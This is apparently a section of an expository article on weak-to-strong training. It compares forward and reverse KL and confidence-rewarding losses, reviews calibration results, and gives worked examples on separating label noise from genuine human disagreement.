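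A newer proof by Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoids both assumptions but adds a remainder term. It gives one inequality for each direction of error. The remainder vanishes when the student predicts like an average of the teachers that different training data could have produced. Xu, Yao and colleagues suggest using several teachers to approximate that average.

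These results don't protect a student that can copy its teacher exactly, because the guaranteed gain falls to zero along with the disagreement between them. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, and distilled it on-policy with reverse KL towards its own earlier version. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. It fell to the same level when the teacher was instead a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the earlier version, even though that teacher scored slightly better than the student on the tests.

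### Accuracy with forward and reverse losses

Yao and colleagues tested their proposal on two sets of paired replies, one about harmlessness (CAI-Harmless) and one about helpfulness (part of HH-RLHF). The models had to predict which reply people preferred. They used two model families with four sizes each, which gave six pairs of weak teacher and stronger student per family, or twelve comparisons across the two datasets. Each student made one pass through 4,000 weakly labelled examples, and the results are averages over three runs.

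In the GPT-2 family, reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL in all twelve comparisons. With Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the reverse losses gave higher accuracy in only seven of twelve. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would come up 39% of the time. Yao and colleagues suggest that the Pythia teachers are better and so produce less noise for reverse KL to remove.

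Their explanation about noisy small probabilities is hard to apply here, because each question has only two answers and so there is no set of unlikely alternatives to ignore. A student that could match every label would do so with either direction of KL. A more likely explanation is that the student can't match them all, and reverse KL gives confident labels more influence. Suppose the student can't tell four questions apart, and the teacher gives A 30% on three of them and 99% on the fourth. Forward KL averages the probabilities, which gives A 47%, so the student answers B. Reverse KL averages the log odds, which gives A 63%.

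One confident label has outweighed three uncertain ones. This helps if the teacher is usually right when it is confident, but does harm if it is confidently wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confident mistakes can completely destabilise a student when the questions differ from those the teacher trained on. The GPT-2 experiments used teachers and students trained on the same kind of data, where confidence is more reliable.

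Yao and colleagues also tested reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL without the term that rewards the student's entropy. It matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in ten of the twelve GPT-2 comparisons. Without the entropy term, the student minimizes its loss on a 60–40 label by putting all the probability on A. On a 50–50 label, the loss is the same for every prediction, so it doesn't change the student's.

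Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an uncertain teacher then interferes less with a capable student. They found that combining ordinary and reverse cross-entropy consistently improved performance. Their analysis also favours low-entropy students, which is reasonable when each question has one right answer.

### What happened to calibration

The experiments comparing forward and reverse losses measured accuracy, which depends only on which answer gets more than half the probability. A student could raise every 60% prediction to 99% without changing its accuracy.

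The same group had already measured calibration, but only with forward KL, in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They used GPT-2 and Pythia models on the harmlessness data, and larger students tended to have a higher ECE. When the smallest Pythia model taught the larger ones for more epochs, their accuracy and ECE both fell towards the teacher's, so closer imitation improved calibration but lost some of the students' advantage in accuracy. GPT-2-XL became less accurate than its small teacher.

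They prove that on two-answer questions, the student's calibration error can differ from the teacher's by at most

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-\overline{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}}}.$$

At a divergence of only 0.01 nats, this bound allows a difference of 10 percentage points. It also holds for reverse KL, so it gives no reason to prefer either direction.

Other work tries to preserve the weak model's uncertainty. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that chat models are often more accurate than the pretrained models they came from, but worse calibrated. They use the pretrained model to correct the chat model's confidence without using ground-truth labels.

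In one example, a strong model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half, for an average of 40%. A weaker model always gives 50% and is known to be calibrated, so the strong model's average is too low. Under squared error, the smallest correction that makes the averages agree raises the strong model's forecasts to 20% and 80%. The corrected forecasts keep the strong model's distinction between good and bad cases and match the weaker model's average.

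The method cut ECE by more than 40% in tests on three families of 8-billion-parameter models and three common multiple-choice benchmarks. The proof uses the same Pythagorean geometry as the reverse-KL theorem, but assumes that the weak model is calibrated. Whether to trust a weak model's uncertainty therefore depends on that model's calibration, and the strong model's higher accuracy isn't enough to decide this.

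### Two supervisors who are 60–40

Two supervisors can both give answer A 60% probability and answer B 40% for different reasons. The first labels questions of fact where A is always correct, but it learned from annotators who pressed the wrong button 40% of the time. The second judges which of two policies is fairer, and 60% of the people it learned from sincerely prefer A.

The student receives the same label from both. The table shows where different losses would take a student that can match any target.

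| Loss | Student's probability for A |
|---|---|
| Forward or reverse KL | 60% |
| Ordinary and reverse cross-entropy in equal parts | 69% |
| Confidence loss with $\alpha=0.5$, student leaning to A | 80% |
| Confidence loss with $\alpha=0.5$, student leaning to B | 30% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 100% |

Even when the student can't match every label, reverse KL changes its probabilities little if the labels are this close to 50%, which is consistent with what Zucchet and Linderman found for flat teachers. If the supervisor says 50% on one question and 70% on another, and the student can't tell them apart, it learns to say 60.4% on both under reverse KL and 60% under forward KL. The larger changes come from the terms that reward confidence.

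On the factual questions, raising the correct answer's probability from 60% to 100% is an improvement. A student that samples its answers from its distribution goes from 60% accuracy to 100%. A student that always gives its most probable answer was already right every time, so it gains only more accurate confidence.

On the fairness question, the same change removes the view of 40% of the people. The confidence loss can also make a student that leaned towards B give the minority's answer 70% of the time. The student's disagreement on a factual question is some evidence that the supervisor made a mistake, since the student may know more, but its leaning on a question of values may only reflect which opinions were common in its pretraining data.

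No loss that uses only $p$ and $q$ can treat the two supervisors differently. Let $v$ be the share of people who really prefer A, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a person presses the wrong button. The share $s$ of labels for A then satisfies

$$2s-1=(2v-1)(1-2\varepsilon).$$

We can learn $s$ from the labels, but this gives us only one equation with two unknowns. The next table shows three situations in which A gets 60% of the labels.

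| People who prefer A | Wrong button | Two people agree | One person repeats the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 52% | 52% |
| 70% | 25% | 52% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 0% | 52% | 100% |

### Evidence that could separate them

Collecting one label each from more people doesn't help, because two people agree 52% of the time in every row. Asking the same people again does help, and it would also help with the raters in preference data. If people repeat their answers 62.5% of the time, the error rate is 25%, and the equation gives a true split of 70–30. An engineer could then train the student on 70–30, which would remove the noise but keep the minority answer.

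The calculation assumes that a person's mistakes are independent from one occasion to the next. Someone who remembers their earlier answer, or who misreads the question the same way twice, will appear to have a firm view.

Querying a model supervisor again is less useful, because it gives the same 60% each time. Training several supervisors on separate sets of labels shows how much of that figure comes from chance variation in training. If they give 95%, 20% and 65%, most of the doubt comes from that variation, and pooling their answers will help. If they all give 60%, the doubt comes from the labels, but the question may still have a definite answer, because every supervisor trained on labels with 40% random errors will end up near 60%.

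Supervisors can also make the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues stress that a weak model's errors depend on the example rather than occurring at random, so models of similar size and training may all fail on the same hard questions. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement among the same number of models with independent errors.

For factual questions, a small set of carefully checked answers would largely show whether the student should sharpen the supervisor's probabilities. Where the supervisor assigned 60% to its preferred answer, sharpening is justified if that answer is right nearly every time, but if it is right about 60% of the time, the doubt was accurate. EleutherAI similarly argues that weak-to-strong training needs checks from a source more reliable than the supervisor. *Trust Functions* offers a less laborious filter, which uses a model's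 internal activations to estimate which weak labels are correct. Neither approach helps with the fairness question, which has no correct label.

On open questions, it may be better to give supervisors a third answer, "people reasonably disagree about this." They could then report directly that a question is open, so the student wouldn't have to infer it from a split in their answers. When most supervisors choose the third answer, even reverse cross-entropy would teach the student to give it.
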